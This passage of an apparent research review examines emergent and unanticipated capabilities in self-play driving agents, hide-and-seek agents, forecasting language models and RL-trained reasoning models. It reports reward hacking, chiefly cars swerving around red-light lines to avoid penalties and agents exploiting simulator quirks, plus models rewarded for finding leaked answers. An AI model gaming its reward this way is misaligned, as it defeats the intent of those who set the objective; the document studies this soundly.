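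| Two cars on course to collide, one behind a stop line | 63 | No collisions |
| The same, with stop lines hidden from the network | 63 | Yielding changed in one scenario |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking across | 64 | Car passed behind in 71%, stopped in 14%, drove across in front in 15% |

In each of the 63 meetings, the cars would have crashed if both had kept their speed, but they never collided. The car on the main road had priority, yet it yielded in 59% of the meetings, so the cars followed the priority rule less often than if they had chosen at random which one yielded. A tester who counted only collisions would miss this and conclude that the cars had learned to give way.

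Hiding the stop lines confirms that the cars weren't using them. In 62 of the 63 scenarios, the same car yielded as before. In the other, the car on the side road yielded only when it couldn't see the line. The network had received the lines as input throughout training, but nothing in the reward depended on them.

So the cars had some other way to settle who goes first. Both run the same network, so almost any consistent habit works as long as both follow it. A human driver on the main road doesn't share the habit and expects the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely causes of their system's failures. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead the cars were predicting, because braking when another car gets close might have been enough.

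Sisask and colleagues report that cars yielded to moving pedestrians in 85% of cases, but this includes the 71% in which the car drove over the crosswalk behind the person. The car stopped in only 14% of cases, less often than it did for waiting pedestrians. The difference makes sense if the car had learned to avoid collisions but not to be courteous. It can steer behind someone walking at a steady speed, but it can't tell when a waiting person will step out. Pedestrians in training crossed on fixed paths and never waited for a car to let them go.

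Similarly, the cars almost always turned from the correct lane but did not change lanes as people do. They moved over only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns, while for right turns they usually moved over almost immediately.

### Going around the red light

The reward did penalise running red lights, but the cars learned to run them without a penalty. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it touches the line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can swerve into that lane, drive around the line and enter the junction on red. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

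The training score couldn't have revealed this, because it registered no violation. The team found it by testing the cars in CARLA, which has its own check for red lights, and watching 110 of the violations CARLA reported. About 16% involved the oncoming lane. The other 84% were largely due to different definitions of a violation. Training didn't penalize a car that had crossed the line before the light turned red, but CARLA still counted a violation if the car wasn't fully inside the junction.

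Gigaflow's cars almost never ran red lights in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues believe that its designers modelled the lights and the penalty much as their own team did, and have no explanation for the difference. Only one of the two teams reports this loophole despite their apparently similar rewards, which suggests that reading the reward function isn't enough to predict whether training will exploit it.

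### Why the Tartu cars scored lower

The gap between the two systems is large in CARLA and smaller in Waymax.

| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The transformer lost points in CARLA mainly for breaking rules and failing to finish routes. Collisions explain little of its gap with Gigaflow, since it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's cars did. It left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to its next point, and got stuck in 17%. Some of these failures happened in tight turns where it had enough room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar to their cars, which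 had trained only on Tartu, whereas Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps.

Cars also lose points for stop-sign violations. The researchers watched 117 violations and found that in 62% of them the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Gigaflow's cars rarely broke this rule, but we can't tell whether they learned it without being penalized for breaking it. The main text of the Gigaflow paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the paper's definition of the reward mentions only red lights.

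Scale may be another reason. Gigaflow's drivers had about 170 times as much experience as the Tartu transformer, and their networks were about ten times as large. Sisask and colleagues say that longer training and larger models might help, though model size made little difference in their preliminary experiments. More training may not be enough for traffic rules, because if nothing in the reward depends on a stop line, more training won't reinforce responding to it.

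Hidden variation in training was essential. The team varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, and didn't include the variation in the network's input. Drivers trained without it made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently from those in the training simulator. Like Gigaflow's policy, the transformer has no memory, so it can't use past responses to adjust to its car. It can only learn to drive in a way that works for the whole range.

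### Driving among strangers

A self-play driver that does well among copies of itself may do worse among other drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this on 1,000 difficult scenarios from recorded traffic, with dense junctions, merges and blocked lanes, and varied what controlled the other cars. Their self-play driver scored 59.5 out of 100 when the others were copies of it, but only 46.7 when they followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead.

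They conclude that pure self-play under standard rewards makes a driver overfit to the opponents it trained with. Part of the drop, though, apparently occurs because traffic made up of self-play cars is easier to drive in. The three other drivers that had no self-play component also did 5 to 6 points better in that traffic, although they had never trained with those cars. The self-play driver gained almost 13 points, so perhaps 7 of those come from familiarity. It also trained with a simple fixed reward and without Gigaflow's mixture of driving styles, so the result doesn't show that Gigaflow's policy has the same weakness.

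Self-play also gives drivers no incentive to move as people do. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. Its method keeps them close to a model of human driving. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the closest of several attempts by an ordinary self-play driver was on average 12.7 m from the human driver's path, compared with 4.1 m using SPACeR's method. The ordinary driver collided about as rarely as SPACeR's, so a collision count would hardly distinguish them.

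All the drivers described so far receive a list of nearby objects and their positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driver in the Gigaflow style, then used it to train a second network that receives only images. After they adapted the second network to real camera images, it was competitive with systems that had learned from human driving, though only in benchmarks so far and not on a road.

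### Driving on the left

Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, report what they call emergent left-hand driving. Their simulator, TerraZero, fills real road maps with randomly generated traffic. They trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on the others' maps. One had trained only on American cities, where people drive on the right. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, it scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

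The American policy could drive on the left although nobody had trained it to. The designers had supplied most of what it needed. The map data contain the direction of each lane, and the reward penalises driving against it. A policy that follows the lane direction will drive on the left wherever the lanes run that way. The result shows that the network learned this general rule rather than simply keeping right, which would have worked equally well on every map it trained on but failed badly where traffic keeps left.

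Driving on the left also means handling turns differently. In Singapore, right turns cross oncoming traffic, whereas in the United States left turns do. A single realism score, averaged over about 100 scenarios, doesn't show how well the policy handled those turns. Gigaflow also performed well on a benchmark that includes left-hand traffic, but this is less surprising because its designers randomly mirrored the training maps.

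TerraZero also has the better results on standard tests, scoring 94.2 on val14. On InterPlan, a set of unusual situations such as construction zones and jaywalkers, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. The InterPlan result reflects design more than emergence, since Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the training scenarios with construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers.

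### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of unplanned strategies comes from an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). Simulated figures played in teams in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps, and they could lock objects in place. Hiders earned a point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so players earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

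| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
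| Later | Hiders lock every box before the seekers can use it |

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved, so the players generated their own curriculum. The hiders took only about 10 million games to learn to counter the ramps by locking them, but the seekers then took about 270 million to counter that. The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and the play at 200 million games would have supported that expectation.

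Riding on boxes, which the team called "box surfing", worked because the simulator let players push themselves along whether or not their feet were on the ground. If a player stood on a box and held on to it, pushing itself also moved the box. The designers had written this rule but hadn't known that it made surfing possible. In some versions, hiders used another quirk of the simulator to get rid of the ramps by forcing them out through the walls.

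The researchers noticed these strategies by watching games and tracking how far the players moved boxes and ramps. Reward alone would have been a poor guide, because one team's gain is the other's loss, and a rise in the seekers' score doesn't indicate what they have started doing.

The skills transferred only partly. Experience helped the trained players with three of five new tasks. But players that started from scratch learned to build a shelter around an object slightly faster than the trained players did, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Their skill at building shelters was evidently specific to the game they had trained in.

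### Forecasting, where prediction is the goal

Developers train language models to forecast by rewarding them directly for predicting real events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, whereas in driving and hide-and-seek any prediction is a by-product. They use questions whose answers are already known but came after the model's training text ends.

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.7 and a forecaster says p. The average score is

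0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The second term is zero only when p is 0.7, so an honest forecast gets the best (lowest) average score, 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster who knows only the true chance can avoid it. A simpler reward of one point for being on the right side of 0.5 would give forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score, so the model would have no reason to be well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

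But each question has only one outcome. If the event happens, as is more likely, the forecaster who said 0.9 scores 0.01 and the honest one scores 0.09. A training update based on that question would push the model towards overconfidence. Only the average over many questions corrects this. Distinguishing these two forecasters with reasonable confidence would take about 84 independent questions of this kind, and real forecasters usually differ by much less than 0.2.

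Training on resolved questions works. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. It was at least as accurate as o1, a much more capable general model from OpenAI, and considerably better calibrated.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions generated automatically from news articles. It matched much larger commercial models at predicting events from May to August 2025, and it also became better calibrated on standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. The training rewarded good probabilities about news events and apparently improved the model's more general ability to judge when an answer is likely to be right. A model can become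 better calibrated without gaining knowledge, however, by learning to doubt its wrong answers.

### Leaked answers and human forecasters

Forecasting results on past events are easy to inflate because the answers can leak into the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this happens in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search engine restricted to articles from before a certain date can still return pages edited later, and its ranking may reflect what later became important. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test built in 2025 includes the resolved question "Will this minister resign before 2030?", the answer has to be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2030.

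Leaks do more damage in training than in a test. If some articles contain the answer, the model earns the most reward by finding and trusting them, so training may produce a model that appears to forecast well but is actually good at finding leaks. Chandak and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a fixed archive of news articles instead of live search. The cleanest solution is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, which is slow.

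ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, the institute reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models had been improving steadily, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters around late 2026, with an uncertainty of more than a year. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to which is better now.

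Tournament results were similar in 2025. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, ahead of most of the several hundred human entrants but behind the best. A single tournament has so few questions that luck affects the ranking considerably. Still, developers of forecasting systems can measure how far they have to go because they know which ability they are trying to produce, whereas the hide-and-seek designers had no measure of box surfing until they saw it.

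## What makes a capability emergent or unanticipated

Researchers have used the word "emergent" for tool use in hide-and-seek, skilled driving in Gigaflow and left-hand driving in TerraZero. The word can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others. Each can be true on its own:

| Claim | A case where only this claim holds |
|---|---|
| Smaller models lack the capability | A developer trains three sizes of model on long multiplication, correctly expects only the largest to learn it, and tests all three as they slowly improve |
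| The capability appears suddenly during training | A researcher trains small models to continue repeated sequences, knows roughly when the skill will arrive, and measures it throughout |
| Nobody trained for it by name | Hiders run away from seekers. The reward doesn't mention running, but anyone would expect it, and the researchers were watching |
| Nobody predicted it | A model trained on mathematics improves steadily and ends up far above what forecasters expected on a public test |
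| Nobody tested it | A developer trains a model on 30 languages, expects it to learn them all, and checks only ten |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a forecasting competition in which researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022.

Anyone with access to the models can check the claims that a capability is absent from smaller models and that it appears suddenly. The other claims are about what people intended, expected or checked, so they can be true of one team and false of another. Here, an emergent capability is absent or too weak to measure at one scale or stage of training but present at a larger or later one. An unanticipated capability is one that the designers did not train for by name, predict or test for. Box surfing was both emergent and unanticipated. Merging in Gigaflow was emergent, but a team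 that rewards cars for getting through traffic safely could well have expected it.

### The 2022 definition

Much of the confusion goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Taken literally, this definition requires neither suddenness nor surprise. But they also write that performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it, that extrapolating from smaller models wouldn't have predicted this, and that the models' training didn't explicitly include the tasks. They add that we probably don't know the full range of tasks these models can do.

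Wei and colleagues describe a sudden jump in ability between one size of model and the next. This doesn't imply a jump during the training of any one model, although readers easily confuse the two. Later writers have made suddenness part of the definition of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites Wei and colleagues for abilities that "appear suddenly" past a threshold.

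Whether smaller models lack an ability also depends on how they are trained. Wei and colleagues say that better data might produce the same ability in a smaller model. Soon afterward, LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, because its developers used more and better-filtered text.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

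*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a model's overall performance with its specific skills. It measures overall performance by the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, calculated with the same formula as in the coin example. As developers increase model size, data and computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which they can extrapolate to estimate the next model's loss before training it.

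Specific skills improved much less regularly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

A model can learn a skill while its overall loss hardly changes. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and a model's average loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has learned to add perfectly, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.000005.

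Both papers describe models that are long out of date, so their examples don't show what current models can or can't do. But the problem they raised, that forecasting a model's loss doesn't tell us what skills it will have, remains.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

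| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the accuracy per token rises modestly, from 80% to 99%, while the score for whole answers goes from poor to excellent. The model in the first row gets one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions and look as if it can't do the task. Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

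They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the models' answers fixed and counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They could also create jumps deliberately in a series of image-compression networks. The networks improved smoothly, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the team counted only images reconstructed to within a chosen error.

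They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. I find this less convincing than the experiments, because the figure depends partly on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim language models can't have emergent abilities. Yet according to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that their paper had "debunked" such abilities. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing metrics can disguise gradual progress. They had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

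CSET adds that the strict metric is often the one that matters, since a program that almost works may be no more useful than one that doesn't work at all. It also points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps, and a metric is only useful as a warning if somebody thinks of it before the jump.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) raises the related objection that a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when only five models span a huge range of sizes. With many more models, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from models that still performed poorly.

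### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests, regardless of size.

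On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The team rescored the two exam tests with a smooth metric, the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained.

They also tried the Brier score, and the result shows that smooth metrics can mislead too. The score improved well before the threshold, which looks like gradual learning. But a model that knows nothing about a four-option question can get a Brier score of 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 0.25:

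(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. They had learned to be less confident in their guesses but still couldn't answer the questions.

Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers some support from a different task, where models of different sizes mostly acquired an ability at about the same loss. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to one set of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens. Scores also rose gradually past that threshold, so the result is better evidence that weaker models lack the ability than that the ability appears suddenly.

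### Sudden changes under smooth metrics

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of suddenness in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints (copies saved during training). The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each had ten training runs that started from different random numbers.

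In one task, the model receives the digits from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and has to predict the 9. The probability it gives to the right answer stays very low for much of training and then rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of this jump varies from run to run. Larger models make it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never do.

Slow growth among very small probabilities might not show on a graph, so the team also looked inside the models. A transformer has components called attention heads, which control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The team copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it, which couldn't. This recovered most of the missing performance. The change was therefore in the network, not just in the scoring, although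 the models were small and the tasks simple.

Chance differences between runs help to reconcile the two sides. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% at a different moment, their average climbs in ten-point steps and looks gradual. Conversely, training only one model of each size can make gradual improvement look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition did either well or badly on longer numbers, depending on their random start. By choosing among the runs, the researchers could draw either a smooth curve or a sudden jump. If a smaller model seems to lack a skill, another run of the same size may therefore have it.

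Skills can also disappear. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a few solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the pattern answers 4. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The swings remained when the team scored probabilities instead of answers. Meanwhile, the loss and the results on common tests, including mathematical word problems, looked stable. The model apparently still knew how to do arithmetic, but used it on these questions only at some points in training.

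The metric objection therefore explains some cases but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches the same conclusion and treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

These studies all examine models that learn to predict text or similar sequences. Training on scored scenarios may not provide even a smooth overall measure, because the reward in a game like hide-and-seek is a poor guide to what the players have learned.

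### Forecasting when a capability will arrive

If a capability depends on some internal structure that forms earlier, that structure could serve as a warning. The preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A comes up again, the model predicts B. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an earlier study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer acquired this kind of ability abruptly.

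Induction normally needs two kinds of attention head. One attends to the token just before the current one, and the other uses that information to find the earlier A and copy the B that followed it. The previous-token head forms first. Howe's rule raises an alarm when that head's strength passes a fixed level, then forecasts when induction will appear.

He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, because it was detecting the change as it happened.

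Howe then preregistered a forecast that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. However, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and induction, so the forecast would have failed.

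The alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843 across 80 runs. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore implies induction at about step 5,950. Howe registered a new forecast that induction would occur at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step (5,550 to 6,800 in this example), and it was right in all five runs at a new learning rate. Five runs are very few, since a forecast that was right only 55% of the time would be right in all five about once in twenty attempts.

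He also trained models that couldn't learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, these models set off no false alarms. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Requiring early signs of the behaviour as well as the previous-token head eliminated the false alarms. But a developer would need to understand the capability fairly well to know that the early signs were also needed.

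This is careful work on a very small scale, by one author with one graphics card. The forecasts cover one capability in two-layer models. In public models of up to about a billion parameters, Howe checked only that the warning signal came before the capability. He registered his predictions in his own public code repository rather than with a third party. No independent replication seems to exist yet.

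### When and which

Even if the method worked for the largest models, it would forecast only when a named capability will arrive, not which capabilities will arrive. Howe had to know what induction was, have a test for it and know which structure comes before it. He says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. *Observational Scaling Laws* has a similar limit, since it predicts scores on tests that already existed.

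Nobody had thought of box surfing, so nobody could have forecast it this way. CSET states the general problem: "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure".

Developers might get around this by looking for signs of sudden change without naming a capability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time during training. Such a signal might prompt a developer to investigate, but it doesn't identify what the model has learned, and it may not even be a sign of learning. In earlier experiments on simpler networks, Howe found a signal that needed no labelled answers and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed when he tested it on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training.

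### Unanticipated by whom?

A capability can surprise some people and not others. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues cite this as an example of a product with far more capabilities than its apparent purpose suggests. The discovery would hardly have surprised anyone who had used GPT-3 directly.

Even experts can misjudge what a larger model will be able to do. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and they doubted that scale would be enough to solve the problem. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the major changes they had proposed, mainly because it was much larger.

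A capability may also be unanticipated because nobody used the information that would have let them predict it. Box surfing and the Tartu cars' way around red lights both depended on rules the designers had written, so someone looking for loopholes might have found them in the code before training began. This kind of oversight is much easier to fix than a failure to foresee a skill that nobody could have predicted from the information available.

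Whether a capability counts as anticipated also depends on how precise the prediction has to be. It was easy to predict that Gigaflow's cars would learn to handle traffic, but not that after 10 billion steps they would merge from the leftmost lane, though not reliably. A developer who made only the first prediction could call merging expected or unexpected, whichever sounded better. A claim that nobody anticipated a capability is therefore most useful when it specifies who made predictions, when, with access to what, and in how much detail. Howe's registered forecasts meet this standard, while most reports of surprise rely on what people remember expecting.

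People discover some capabilities long after training has ended. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to work step by step. It greatly improved models' results in mathematics without any further training. Before its discovery, a tester could have wrongly concluded that a model lacked a skill because of how the tester asked.

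## Whether training creates a capability or brings out one already there

Chain-of-thought prompting works on models that have already finished training, so the ability it reveals must already have been there. An improvement during scored training is harder to interpret, because the model may have gained an ability or may have become more likely to use one it already had.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict what a system will be able to do. By testing the base model harder, a developer could find a latent ability, one the model has but rarely shows, but no test of the base model would reveal an ability that training creates later.

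Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether training usually creates new capabilities in language models or brings out ones already there. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can grade thousands of answers, and from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

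pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A test with one attempt would almost always record a failure, and even a test with 1,000 attempts would miss the ability more than a third of the time.

On a set of problems, researchers average pass@k over all of them. Training can then raise the score at small k and lower it at large k, as in this invented example with two problems:

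| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions that had been given scored training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics test set than its trained version.

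With so many attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. The answers in AIME, a hard American school contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model solved 25 of these on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. On AIME it did so for five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, since a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

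If anything, the comparison disadvantaged the base models, because Yue and colleagues gave them no solved examples in the prompt, and such examples usually help a base model.

The way scored training works gives a reason to expect this result. A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per update, fewer than 1% of the updates will include a success. In their experiments with five models, ordinary scored training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

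### What training changed in the answers

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems. They took a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before scored training and right afterwards. "Wrong" here meant wrong in a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, with some randomness in its choices:

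| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model could already solve every problem that training had apparently fixed, and a developer who had allowed it 64 attempts would have seen this. These are easy problems, though, so the result is little evidence about difficult ones.

In a similar model that had already learned to follow instructions, most of the early improvement was in how it formatted answers. The grader accepted an answer only inside certain markers, which the model usually left out before training. It therefore scored only 5%, although it reached the right answer 27.5% of the time. After training, it scored 17.5% and reached the right answer 30.8% of the time. The rise in correct answers was within the margin of error. Another 2,000 training steps from an early plateau raised correct answers from 30% to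 41%, which Du and colleagues regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

They also compared training with putting a few solved examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the untrained model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that training achieved. On MATH-500, a harder set, training raised the score from 36.0% to 61.4%, while the examples raised it to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

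### A few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt, and 19.3% after scored training. The team then had the two versions write answers together. They used the trained version's token wherever the two versions' most probable next tokens differed, and the base model wrote everything else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained version, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

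The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to open with that word, with no other change, recovered 35% of the gain.

The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could evidently carry out most of the steps, but it didn't reliably choose the right ones. The other 4% came from a model that had already been through the training, and each of those tokens affected everything after it. The 96% is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the ability was there all along. When the team used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, the base model solved only 14.7% of the problems. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait", which often precede a check, didn't reproduce the benefit either. The borrowed tokens also made the answers almost twice as long.

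The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

If training only made the base model's most probable answers more frequent, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method that approximately raises the probability of each whole answer to a power. If the power is 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Without any training, the method nearly matched scored training on MATH-500 and did better on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

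Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on three other base models. It raised their MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but scored training raised them about 10 points more than that. They also tried the method on AIME with two of the models and found no consistent gain. At least for hard problems and answers of limited length, training does more than reinforce the answers the base model was already likely to give.

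### Puzzles that no attempt solved

The best evidence that scored training can create a capability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's training text. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a particular sequence of colours.

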